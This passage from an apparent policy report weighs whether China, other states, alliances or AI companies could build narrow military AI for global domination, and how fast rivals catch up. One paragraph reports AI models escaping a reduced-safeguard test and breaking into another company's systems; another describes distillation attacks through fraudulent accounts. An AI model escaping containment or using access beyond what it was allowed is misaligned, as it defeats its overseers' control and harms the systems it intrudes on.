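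The PLA's stated ambition is also smaller than the one Turchin describes. Wang and colleagues describe its most ambitious goal as matching or exceeding the American military by the middle of the century. A government might hide a plan for domination behind such a goal, and the procurement documents would look much the same whether or not it did.

### Does central rule make coordination easy?

A one-party state has some advantage in coordination because its leader can order everyone to cooperate. Xi Jinping heads the Communist Party, the state and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He has the power over budgets and rival services that the Pentagon's integration team lacks. But he also needs accurate reports of what works, and officials whose careers depend on pleasing their superiors have a strong reason to hide failures.

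Chinese leaders have been trying to join the civilian and military sectors since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a central part of his defence policy. The repeated efforts of three leaders suggest that orders from the top are not enough. McFaul and colleagues report that the government still protects state firms from competition, especially for major weapons, and that private firms still face high barriers. Private companies now win many AI contracts, but the study could not establish whether the policy was the reason.

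The Chinese government has more power over companies than the American one. Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a company that refused the PLA as publicly as Anthropic refused the Pentagon would be taking a very serious risk. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes PLA requests for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and iFlytek's algorithms. But a successful company that complies still has little commercial reason to put its best engineers on a contract worth $170,000, and officials may not be able to tell if it assigns weaker ones.

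Xi has also had trouble deciding how to organise the PLA's information forces. At the end of 2015 he created the Strategic Support Force to solve the coordination problem by bringing space, cyber and electronic warfare under one command. In April 2024, little more than eight years later, he dissolved it and set up an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, which runs the networks that connect the rest of the military. All three answer directly to the Central Military Commission. The new arrangement may well be better, since it removes a layer of command and makes one body responsible for the networks, but the new forces had to start by moving people and systems around. This looks rather like the Pentagon's repeated changes of management at Maven and Replicator.

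Corruption is a more serious problem because it damages the weapons themselves. In 2023 the department that buys the PLA's equipment publicly asked for tips about corrupt purchases dating back to October 2017. Li Shangfu had run the department for most of that time before becoming defence minister. Xi removed him as minister in October 2023, and the party expelled him in 2024 for bribery. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, who had run the same department before Li. Xi also replaced the leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles.

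In January 2024 Bloomberg reported American intelligence claims that some Chinese missiles contained water instead of fuel and that some silo lids did not open properly. The claim about water can apply only to older missiles, since newer ones mostly use solid fuel, and outsiders cannot verify either claim. Fraud would be especially harmful to a project that connects many narrow systems, because if a bribed inspector approves one faulty component, the whole project can fail even when everything else works. The purges may eventually reduce such fraud, but in the meantime they remove experienced people and may make those who remain afraid to report problems.

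Xi's instructions suggest the work is unfinished. Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 he told the Politburo, the party's top leaders, that the PLA should "gradually establish an intelligent military system". He also asked for better integration of its combat abilities, rigorous tests under combat conditions, and closer supervision of major projects. A leader does not usually ask for realistic testing when he is satisfied with existing tests. However, such speeches are routine and show intentions better than conditions.

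In the same session he insisted on the party's absolute control, saying "The barrel of the gun must always obey the party’s command" (Reuters, *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports*, 2026). Political control slows the PLA because its units generally have a political commissar of equal rank to the commander, and party committees make the important decisions. An AI system that finds a target in seconds saves less time if two officers must then agree about it.

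Probasco and colleagues found strikingly similar requirements in separate procurement requests for security systems at different bases. This may reflect good coordination, if the units were following a common standard, or poor coordination, if they were repeatedly buying nearly the same thing.

China probably coordinates no better than the United States, and may do worse. This comparison is uncertain because the American record comes from public auditors, and China has no equivalent of GAO. Outsiders might not see a well-run Chinese project, or one as badly delayed as CJADC2.

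### Chips

China's clearest technical weakness is in advanced chips. Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Dutch company ASML is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits, and it has never delivered one to China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has to use machines that print with a much longer wavelength of light. It can still make small features by printing a layer in several passes, but every pass adds cost and another chance of error. If 30 extra passes each spoiled 1 per cent of the chips, only 74 per cent would survive. The US controls also cover the fast memory that AI chips need, so making more processors would not be enough.

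These limits matter most for training the largest general-purpose models, which takes huge numbers of chips at once. China had only about 15 per cent of the computing power that Pilz and colleagues counted in 2025. Narrow models need far less. For example, McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory that in May 2025 wanted sixteen Nvidia H100s to study how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost about half a million dollars. Export controls can make it hard to assemble a hundred thousand of these chips secretly, but they are much less likely to prevent a purchase this small.

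McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Some requests were indirect. One unit, for example, wanted ten million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. Many PLA documents require Chinese technology, which supports the argument by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, but the requests show that some units still want them. The documents don't show how many of the chips arrived.

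McFaul and Bresnick conclude that more American computing power would strengthen the Chinese military, partly because the PLA uses commercial language models trained on American chips. They are probably right about those models, and the question matters now because Washington opened a way to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025. US export controls are more an inconvenience than a barrier for the small models in sonar sets and missile seekers, because Chinese factories can make the modest chips that such models need.

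### Electricity, factories and open models

China can partly make up for weaker chips with electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, and in 2024 it added over 350 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity. The larger version of the project costed earlier would need one gigawatt of data centres to run its models. If Chinese chips used three times as much power for the same work, the project would need three gigawatts, which China could easily supply.

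Factories are a bigger advantage. DJI alone makes most of the world's small civilian drones, and China produces about nine-tenths of the rare-earth magnets used in electric motors. The Pentagon is trying to create a drone industry, while China already has one, along with suppliers of motors, batteries and cameras. Under the square law described earlier, a large enough lead in numbers can outweigh better drones. In a long regional war, China's ability to replace its losses could matter more than any difference in software.

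China is weaker in space launch. A project to disarm the United States would also need large numbers of satellites to find targets and perhaps to intercept missiles, and in 2025 SpaceX alone launched more often than all of China.

Chinese companies also publish very capable open-weight models, which PLA units can run on their own computers. McFaul and Bresnick found that in August 2025 one unit wanted a system that used DeepSeek to translate, extract information, and analyse flight paths and images. They also found a document about a DeepSeek system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training ground that could use DeepSeek to attack and penetrate networks. The PLA therefore does not have to pay to develop its own large model, even if the best Chinese models trail the best American ones somewhat.

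### Data and combat experience

Military data is harder to get than any of these. The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, long before its present sensors and weapons existed. PLA writers list scarce data among their main problems, and Wang and colleagues found that they also worry about commanders who do not understand AI. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to compensate for weak officers, but weak officers are also less likely to notice when an aid was trained on poor data.

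China has plenty of data of other kinds. Its cities are full of cameras, and its police have years of practice at recognising faces and vehicles. Both would be useful for the worldwide surveillance in Turchin's plan, but street footage doesn't help a program recognise a submarine. China's navy and air force can also record American ships and aircraft that pass near its coast. These recordings are valuable, but they show how the Americans behave in peacetime, when they are not trying their hardest to hide.

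The PLA is trying to fill the gap. NBR reports that it wants AI-enabled simulations both to train troops who have never fought and to produce data for an eventual "command brain", which PLA researchers regard as distant. The PLA also studies other countries' wars. Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reports that the military newspaper *PLA Daily* urged faster integration of AI after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Chinese soldiers may also have learned directly from Russians. In July 2026 *The Economist* reported, citing anonymous sources familiar with European intelligence, that PLA troops had trained in drone and urban warfare at a Russian base near Volgograd. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* suggests that the PLA wanted to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan in which both sides use large numbers of drones.

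Training of this kind can improve tactics fairly quickly. It is less useful for building detectors unless Russia also hands over its recordings, and those would mostly show Ukrainian drones and vehicles rather than American ships. The United States has an advantage here because its forces used Maven throughout a campaign against Iran and could learn from its mistakes. The advantage is much smaller for a disarming strike, since no country has tried to destroy the arsenal of a major nuclear power.

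## Could another state, a coalition or a company do it?

No single state other than the United States and China has all the resources a narrow-AI project would need. An alliance of rich democracies could find the money and the people, but its members would have to agree on how to use the result, and they are very unlikely to agree to use it to dominate the world. The largest AI companies have money and chips but lack an army and the legal right to attack anyone.

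### Seven other candidates

The table shows what seven other states could bring to such a project. The military figures are for 2025 and come from SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military spending. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the British, Saudi and Emirati AI figures, which mix money already spent with plans and targets. The chip count for Abu Dhabi comes from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The French and Indian investment figures come from the governments' own announcements.

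| State | Military spending | AI investment | Compute | What it lacks most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $190 billion (estimate) | No reliable public total | No reliable public total | Advanced chips and researchers |
| India | $92 billion | About $1.2 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission | At least 38,000 chips in a subsidised pool | Researchers who stay |
| United Kingdom | $89 billion | £2 billion for public compute by 2030 and a £1.1 billion hardware plan | About 21 exaFLOPS of public capacity | Money for sensors and weapons |
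| Saudi Arabia | $83 billion (estimate) | Over $100 billion planned through HUMAIN, a state company | Target of 2.2 gigawatts | Researchers and nuclear weapons |
| France | $68 billion | €109 billion announced in 2025, mostly private | A few thousand chips in national supercomputers | Money for sensors and weapons |
| Israel | $48 billion | No comparable public total | No comparable public total | Money and people |
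| United Arab Emirates | No SIPRI estimate | About $148 billion since early 2024, at home and abroad | Over 4,000 recent Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi's government cloud, and plans for a 5-gigawatt campus | Researchers and nuclear weapons |

The lower of the two ten-year cost estimates is $36 billion a year. That is about 1 per cent of GDP in India, Britain and France, 1.4 per cent in Russia, 3 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 6 per cent in Israel, using the GDP that SIPRI's figures imply. Britain, France and India could just about afford this smaller project if they were willing to spend a larger share of GDP each year for ten years than the Apollo programme took at its peak. The larger project, at $197 billion a year, would cost more than Russia's military budget and would take about a third of Israel's GDP. Both estimates also assume that the state already has nuclear weapons, which rules out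 the Gulf states.

Compute is a smaller obstacle than it looks. CNAS reports that 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, but the figure comes from the same partial 2025 dataset that Pilz and colleagues used, so it is not independent evidence. Britain's 21 exaFLOPS (21 billion billion operations a second) comes almost entirely from Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre at about 550,000 chips, a hundred times as many.

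Even so, a national project can do a lot with a few thousand chips. South Korea's SK Telecom trained a language model with 519 billion parameters on no more than 1,536 chips in about 73 days. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, this would cost at most $8 million, and a program for a sonar set needs much less. Running the models for the leaner project would take about 100 megawatts, twenty times what Isambard-AI draws. One of the 100,000-chip "gigafactories" that the European Union plans would be enough.

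The national programmes mostly neglect data, which may be the most expensive part of a narrow AI system. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries that governments were backing by mid-2026 to make themselves less dependent on foreign AI. India had the most, with 11, and two-fifths of the countries had only one. Only 9 per cent of the projects build or share national datasets, although some armies presumably have secret datasets that this count misses. The language models that countries have trained from scratch all lag far behind the frontier, but that would not matter much for narrow AI.

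Most of these projects also depend on the United States. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. A state hoping to dominate the United States would be buying much of its equipment from American companies.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe how quickly such access can end. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. International access to Fable returned only on 1 July. A state's own narrow models would keep working under such an order, because they run on chips the state already holds. The state would still need to replace the chips when they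 wore out.

General rankings of national AI strength are a poor guide to which states could do this. The 2024 Global AI Index, which Chatham House reproduces, ranks Singapore third, Britain fourth and Israel ninth. But Singapore spent $17 billion on its military in 2025, less than half the yearly cost of the leaner project.

### Russia and Israel

Turchin named Russia and Israel as less likely candidates than the United States and China. Both are still less likely, but the reasons differ between Russia and Israel.

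Russia has a full nuclear arsenal, missile submarines, a large arms industry and years of recordings from a major war. But it already spends 7.5 per cent of its GDP on its military. SIPRI reports that Russia has turned to large numbers of cheap weapons, using drones to partly make up for lost aircraft and armoured vehicles, and that sanctions have made components more expensive. Its digital minister said in late 2022 that about a tenth of its IT workers had left the country, though most still worked for Russian companies. Since Turchin wrote, Russia has probably become much better at drone warfare but moved further from being able to build a worldwide system of satellites, sensors and interceptors. This judgement is less certain than it would be for Britain or France, because about 79 per cent of Russia's defence budget is classified.

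Israel has excellent researchers, many of whom know what an army needs because they have served in military intelligence. Its forces are small and mostly prepare for the same few opponents, which makes their systems easier to connect. But it has about ten million people and an economy of roughly $620 billion. It also received $3.8 billion in American military aid in 2025, equal to about 8 per cent of its own military spending. Israel can gain a large advantage over its neighbours, and arguably already has one, but its economy is too small to pay for global coverage.

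### What Ukraine and Israel have gained

Ukraine's attack drones show that a useful narrow AI system can be cheap. Jamming often cuts the link between a pilot and a small drone in the last few hundred metres, so some drones carry a program that keeps steering towards the chosen target by itself. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That year the Pentagon agreed to pay the software company Auterion about $50 million for 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine, or about $1,500 each.

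The kit saves less money than the improvement in accuracy suggests. Suppose a drone without a kit costs $500 and hits 15 per cent of the time, so each hit costs about $3,300. With a kit, the drone costs $2,000 and hits 75 per cent of the time, so each hit costs about $2,700. The bigger gain is in trained pilots, who each get five times as many hits from the same number of flights. A cheaper kit would save more money.

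Small drones can sometimes do much more damage. On 1 June 2025, after about 18 months of preparation, Ukraine sent 117 of them against bombers at Russian airfields. At an assumed $2,000 each, the drones would have cost less than $250,000. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, including about a third of the cruise-missile carriers at Russia's main bases. American officials thought it had hit closer to 20 and destroyed about ten. Even on Ukraine's count, most of the bombers survived, and the attack did not touch Russia's silos or submarines, so it fell far short of a disarming strike.

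Ukraine's drones are cheap, but its military budget is large. It spent about $84 billion on its military in 2025, which was more than France spent and equal to 40 per cent of Ukraine's GDP. That figure excludes foreign military aid, which SIPRI counts as the donor's spending. At the end of 2025, Russia still occupied about a fifth of the country.

Israel has used AI mainly to choose targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of its armed forces, said in 2023 that one system had produced 100 targets in Gaza in a day, where analysts used to produce 50 in a year. In 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If both figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people. The army denied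 that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database.

Neither account gives a cost or shows that the targets were worth attacking. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, writes that people tend to overestimate what any new technology can do. Producing targets quickly is easy to overvalue in this way. Despite all the targets, Hamas still controlled part of Gaza when a ceasefire began in October 2025.

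Local successes like these depend on local data and access, so they do not amount to global dominance. Israel had watched Gaza for decades and could intercept much of its telephone traffic. Gaza covers 365 square kilometres, while Russia is about 47,000 times as large and controls its own networks. Ukraine's detectors were trained on millions of images of Russian vehicles, which would help little in finding a Chinese submarine. To extend either advantage to another theatre, a state would have to collect new data there, bring weapons within range and defeat an opponent that had studied its methods.

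### An alliance

Countries that cannot afford a project alone could share one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he posted online in 2025, proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and leading AI companies. It would train frontier models, and its members would bring different things:

- The United States would provide most of the AI companies, chip designers such as Nvidia, sites for the data centres, and their security.
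- The Netherlands has the chip-machine maker ASML, and Taiwan has TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips.
- South Korea and Japan supply other parts of the chip industry.
- Britain and Canada have AI researchers and long experience of sharing intelligence with the United States.
- Canada, France and the Scandinavian countries have plentiful and fairly cheap electricity.

The partners would begin with one pilot data centre and training run. If the pilot went well, they would build larger ones and eventually bring in the remaining private and national projects. Belfield expects the American government to make decisions after consulting the others, because voting might end in deadlock or leave the United States outvoted.

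His list suits a general-purpose model, but a narrow-AI project would need allies less for their chips and more for their locations. Norway and Japan lie beside waters that Russian and Chinese submarines use, and Britain and Greenland already host American early-warning radars. Allies could also supply recordings that the United States lacks. Neither the locations nor the recordings would be easy to buy.

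A coalition without the United States would have enough money. In 2025 the European members of NATO spent $559 billion on their militaries. Adding Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia brings the total to about $742 billion, more than twice SIPRI's estimate of China's spending. Belfield discusses a joint project that would combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking with British and Canadian researchers. He regards it as second best, and doubts that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would defy the United States, which protects them from China. Britain has a similar difficulty because its nuclear submarines carry American-made Trident missiles.

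Existing attempts by middle powers to pool AI resources are much less ambitious than a plan to defeat a nuclear power. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend shared regional computing centres, and cite Europe's joint supercomputers and a supercomputer in India that uses Emirati money and American chips. They want such states to be able to keep essential services running if a foreign government withdraws its models.

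Belfield models the larger partnership on the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies. The precedent is less encouraging than he suggests, though he mentions its delays and rising costs. The allies originally promised about $4.5 billion towards development, a small part of the total, so the United States carried most of the cost. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts of the aircraft, and the Pentagon said finding other suppliers would cost $500 million to $600 million. If a member left a narrow-AI partnership and took its radar data with it, the system might be harder to repair than an aircraft programme that had lost a supplier.

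Every new member adds to the budget, but also adds another parliament, another set of secrecy rules and another government that can leave. If ten members must all approve a decision, and each independently does so 90 per cent of the time, it will pass only about 35 per cent of the time. Giving the United States the final say avoids this, but allies are less likely to join if they have no say. As CNAS (2026) observed, trust is already a problem, and many countries are developing their own AI partly in case Washington restricts access or uses their dependence as leverage.

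An alliance would also be poorly suited to seeking domination. Belfield argues that rivals would be less afraid of a surprise attack from a joint project, because the American government could hardly persuade its allies and companies to take part in secret. He counts this as an advantage, as it surely is for world peace, but it would be a serious defect in Turchin's project, since a disarming strike depends on surprise. The members would also have to consider their own position afterwards, because a system able to disarm Russia and China could probably disarm Britain and France too. A coalition might well build better shared surveillance or missile defences and gain a major strategic advantage over one rival, but it seems much less likely that thirty governments would agree to rule everyone else.

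### A company on its own

The largest companies have more money than most states. Alphabet, which owns Google, employs more than 180,000 people and took in over $400 billion in 2025, more than SIPRI's estimate of China's military spending. Anthropic, with only 5,300 employees, raised $65 billion in May 2026, enough to pay for the leaner project for almost two years. Companies also own most of the world's AI chips and employ many of the best researchers.

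Companies are less free to spend this money than governments are. Alphabet's revenue has to cover its ordinary costs first, and the larger project would cost more than the company's annual profit. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the frontier AI companies financially fragile because they depend on investors' continued confidence. Investors who expected a return from software sales would notice if a company spent billions of dollars on undersea sensors.

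A company also lacks things it cannot simply buy. American law forbids private possession of nuclear weapons. Records of submarine sounds and hidden launchers are secret, and a company normally sees them only under a government contract. If a company began to assemble an arsenal, the government could arrest its executives, freeze its accounts or cut the electricity to its data centres. In June, a single letter from a government department was enough to make Anthropic withdraw its own products.

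Cyber operations are the main exception, because a company can attack a network without missiles. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test with reduced safeguards and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment and unclear limits, and reject the claim that the models had "gone rogue". The incident still suggests that a leading company could do serious damage on purpose. But damage to networks would probably be temporary, and the company would have no military forces to take advantage of it.

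Elon Musk's companies come closest to having the other parts. SpaceX and SpaceXAI have rockets, thousands of communications satellites, a very large data centre and their own AI models, all under his control. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. A company can therefore stop a state from carrying out an operation that relies on its equipment, but Musk could not have carried out the attack himself without weapons or a government's permission.

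Companies have conquered territory before, when a state allowed it. By 1803 the East India Company had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. It had this army because the British Crown had given it the right to raise troops and make war, and the Crown took over its territory after the Indian rebellion of 1857. An AI company that wanted similar power would need a government to grant it, or would have to take control of one first. Either way, it would be using a state's weapons and legal authority, and that state would need the resources the project requires.

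## Would rivals catch up before the advantage could be used?

A rival could easily catch up in time. Trailing developers match the best general-purpose models within months, while armed forces usually need years to put a new system into general use. How long a lead lasts therefore depends mostly on which side adopts the technology faster. A rival that finds a way to defeat the technology may not need to have it.

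### The window of sole possession

Suppose the leading state has a working AI capability at month zero. It then needs its fielding time to get the capability into use across its forces. The rival develops the same capability some months later (its lag) and then needs a fielding time of its own. The window of sole possession is the period when only the leader has the system in general use:

window = rival's lag + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

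| Rival's lag | Own fielding time | Rival's fielding time | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 months | 36 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 36 months | 24 months | −6 months |

In the top row, the leader is ready at month 24 and the rival at month 42. The bottom row swaps their fielding times. The rival is then ready at month 30 and the leader at month 36, so the leader, which invented the system, would face the rival's version six months before it could use its own.

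Uncertainty about fielding times can easily exceed the lag. If each military could take anywhere from 18 to 36 months, a six-month lag could give the leader two years of sole possession or leave it a year behind. If both sides field equally fast, the window equals the lag, so a one-year window, Turchin's upper limit, requires a one-year lag.

The formula also assumes that nobody starts fielding before the AI works. But a rival that sees what is coming can build networks and train operators early. If it finished 20 of its 36 months of preparation before it had the AI, it would be ready two months before the leader, and the 18-month window would disappear. The leader can prepare early too, but it knows less about what to prepare for.

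### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI, which combines many test scores into one index, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That figure may understate the gap, because the average difference in score is about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

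The lag in hacking is similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On individual hacking tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's testers, similarly put the model four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking lag at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's next model.

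Public tests probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can train on the questions, even by accident. *How far behind are open models* found that, across 17 tests, open models lagged by four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten where they were private. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's programming ability fell between Claude Opus 4.7's and 4.8's, but on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. The gap may also be growing. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that it could reach nine months, partly because the US had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies elsewhere in Asia.

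Most of these estimates measure the lead from a model's public release. A government that used a model while its maker was still testing it would have a longer lead, perhaps two months longer according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*.

For a narrow system, the lag depends heavily on data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. The team had the same public data as DeepMind. A navy without recordings of American submarines could not copy an American detector so quickly. Its lag could be several years, much longer than any of the figures for general-purpose models.

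### Cheaper models, distillation and theft

The price of a given ability falls quickly. AISI compared the costs of two models on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. A full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus and $1.19 with the DeepSeek model at advertised prices, so the $1,000 assumed earlier for an attempt of this length was much too high for these models. However, the DeepSeek model got less far into the simulated network than an older and weaker Claude model, so it was not a complete substitute for Opus.

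Falling AI prices help a poorer rival most in hacking, where AI is a large part of the cost, and much less where satellites and interceptors account for most of the spending.

Followers can also learn from the leader's models. In distillation, a developer puts questions to one model and trains another on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an outside researcher estimated that these exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Even the lower figure is 23 times the estimated size of the set of worked answers that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected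 nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

It is much less clear how far this moved the Chinese companies forward. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. By its estimate, this should give the American laboratories a lead of 13 months, and distillation wins back about half of it. Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that distillation lets a follower manage with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

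Others think these effects are exaggerated. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the impact of the campaigns Anthropic disclosed as very mixed, and *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is not the main source of Chinese progress. CNAS regards distillation as a serious threat but admits that nobody can measure its effect precisely without training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. The Institute for Progress's figure is therefore only a rough guess. Anthropic says its newer defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

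Distillation matters less for secret narrow systems, because a rival cannot send questions to a detector that runs only on a navy's own ships. Theft may matter more. A model with five million parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 10 megabytes, which is small enough to email. A general-purpose model with a trillion parameters would take up two terabytes, and someone might notice a transfer of that size. An enemy may also be able to recover a small model from a drone it has shot down. The stolen model would still work less well if the thief's sensors differed from the owner's, because it learned from the owner's recordings.

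### How long armed forces take

An article in The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months in AI models is "effectively meaningless" to a military, because armed forces take years to absorb the technology, but it gives no data for this. Another article there says American military certification of a model can take over a year, but gives no source. Both claims are consistent with the Pentagon's slow progress on Maven and on its wider plan to connect its forces. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted in The Cipher Brief, attributes the delay to the gap between a prototype and a system that people trust in operations. He thinks that once both sides have good enough models, the advantage passes to whoever has better operational data and can put the models to work faster.

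The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a more general explanation in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of an innovation depends on how much money it requires and how much an armed force must change its organisation to use it. If both demands are low, many states and groups will adopt it quickly. If it mainly requires money, it will spread to rich states. If it also requires new careers, training and ways of fighting, even rich states may adopt it slowly or fail to adopt it.

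Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganization. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and every other navy could see what it had built. But to fight with carriers, a navy had to buy expensive ships and aircraft and give pilots much of the authority that had belonged to battleship officers. The United States and Japan did this better than Britain, and most navies never did it. Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, is cheap, but he found that older armed groups with established methods were less likely to adopt it than newer ones.

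Applied to narrow AI, the theory suggests something like this:

| Use of narrow AI | Money | Change in organisation | Likely spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering kit for a small drone | Low | Low | Fast |
| Hacking with an adapted general-purpose model | Low | Moderate | Fast |
| One targeting system shared by several services | Moderate | High | Slow |
| Finding and destroying a whole nuclear arsenal | Very high | Very high | Very slow, if at all |

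The ratings are this report's judgements, not Horowitz's, and are based on the costs and cases described earlier. In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz argued that AI from civilian industry should spread quickly and give little lasting advantage to the first military to use it, while AI with only military uses could give a longer lead.

This partly helps Turchin's plan, because the most powerful combinations of narrow AI should also be the slowest to spread. But the leader would be slow to adopt them too, so difficulty lengthens the lead only when the rival finds the system harder to adopt than the leader does. If a more complicated system doubles both fielding times in the original example, to 48 and 72 months, the window grows from 18 to 30 months. If both sides instead go from 24 months to 48, the window stays at six months. The United States and China both have large,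 old military organisations, which should change slowly according to the theory.

The main objection to Horowitz is that an army's capacity to change is hard to measure in advance. He uses signs such as an organisation's age and its spending on experiments, but an army may look rigid in peacetime and change quickly when it is losing a war. Ukraine's forces adopted drones much faster than one would have predicted from their peacetime habits. A rival that felt seriously threatened might likewise field new systems faster than usual.

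### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

A rival that steals the designs for a complex weapon may still be unable to build it. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), argue that copying weapons has become much harder since the early twentieth century. A modern fighter jet has so many interacting parts that its makers learn a great deal by trial and error. Much of this knowledge is held by teams of engineers, suppliers and test pilots who have worked together for years, and never appears in a drawing.

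Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to catch up. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906 and made older battleships obsolete, but Germany had a comparable ship in service within three years. China had much more trouble matching America's F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive spying on American aircraft programmes. The F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's answer, the J-20, followed in 2017, using engines derived from a Russian design because China could not yet make good enough ones itself.

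This argument applies to some narrow AI systems more than others. A trained model is a file, and a copy works as well as the original on the same hardware. A system that combines sensors, networks and missiles is more like the F-22, because its builders must discover which parts interfere with one another. A spy who stole all of its software might still not know why the engineers had rejected the previous version.

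Rivals can also catch up without copying. China now builds its own engines for the J-20 and has developed a second stealth fighter, so American superiority in this field lasted a long time but was not permanent. A rival that cannot build an F-22 may still be able to build a radar or missile that makes the F-22 less useful, usually for less money.

### Does more investment favour attack or defence?

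If both sides keep investing, the leader's advantage may shrink without the rival ever overtaking it. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when attacker and defender both put more resources into the same technology, the extra investment may favour the attacker at first and the defender later.

An invasion is a simple case. If two countries with a long border have very small armies, neither can invade effectively. If their armies are somewhat larger, the attacker can gather its troops at one point and break through, because the defender cannot guard the whole border. If their armies are much larger, the defender can fill the border with troops, leaving no gap.

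Software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose an attacker and a defender search equally hard for the 100 flaws in a program. Each finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws it found and the defender missed, an average of 100 × p × (1 − p).

| Chance of finding each flaw | Average number the attacker can use | Chance that it has at least one |
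|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | practically certain |
| 0.5 | 25 | practically certain |
| 0.9 | 9 | practically certain |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |

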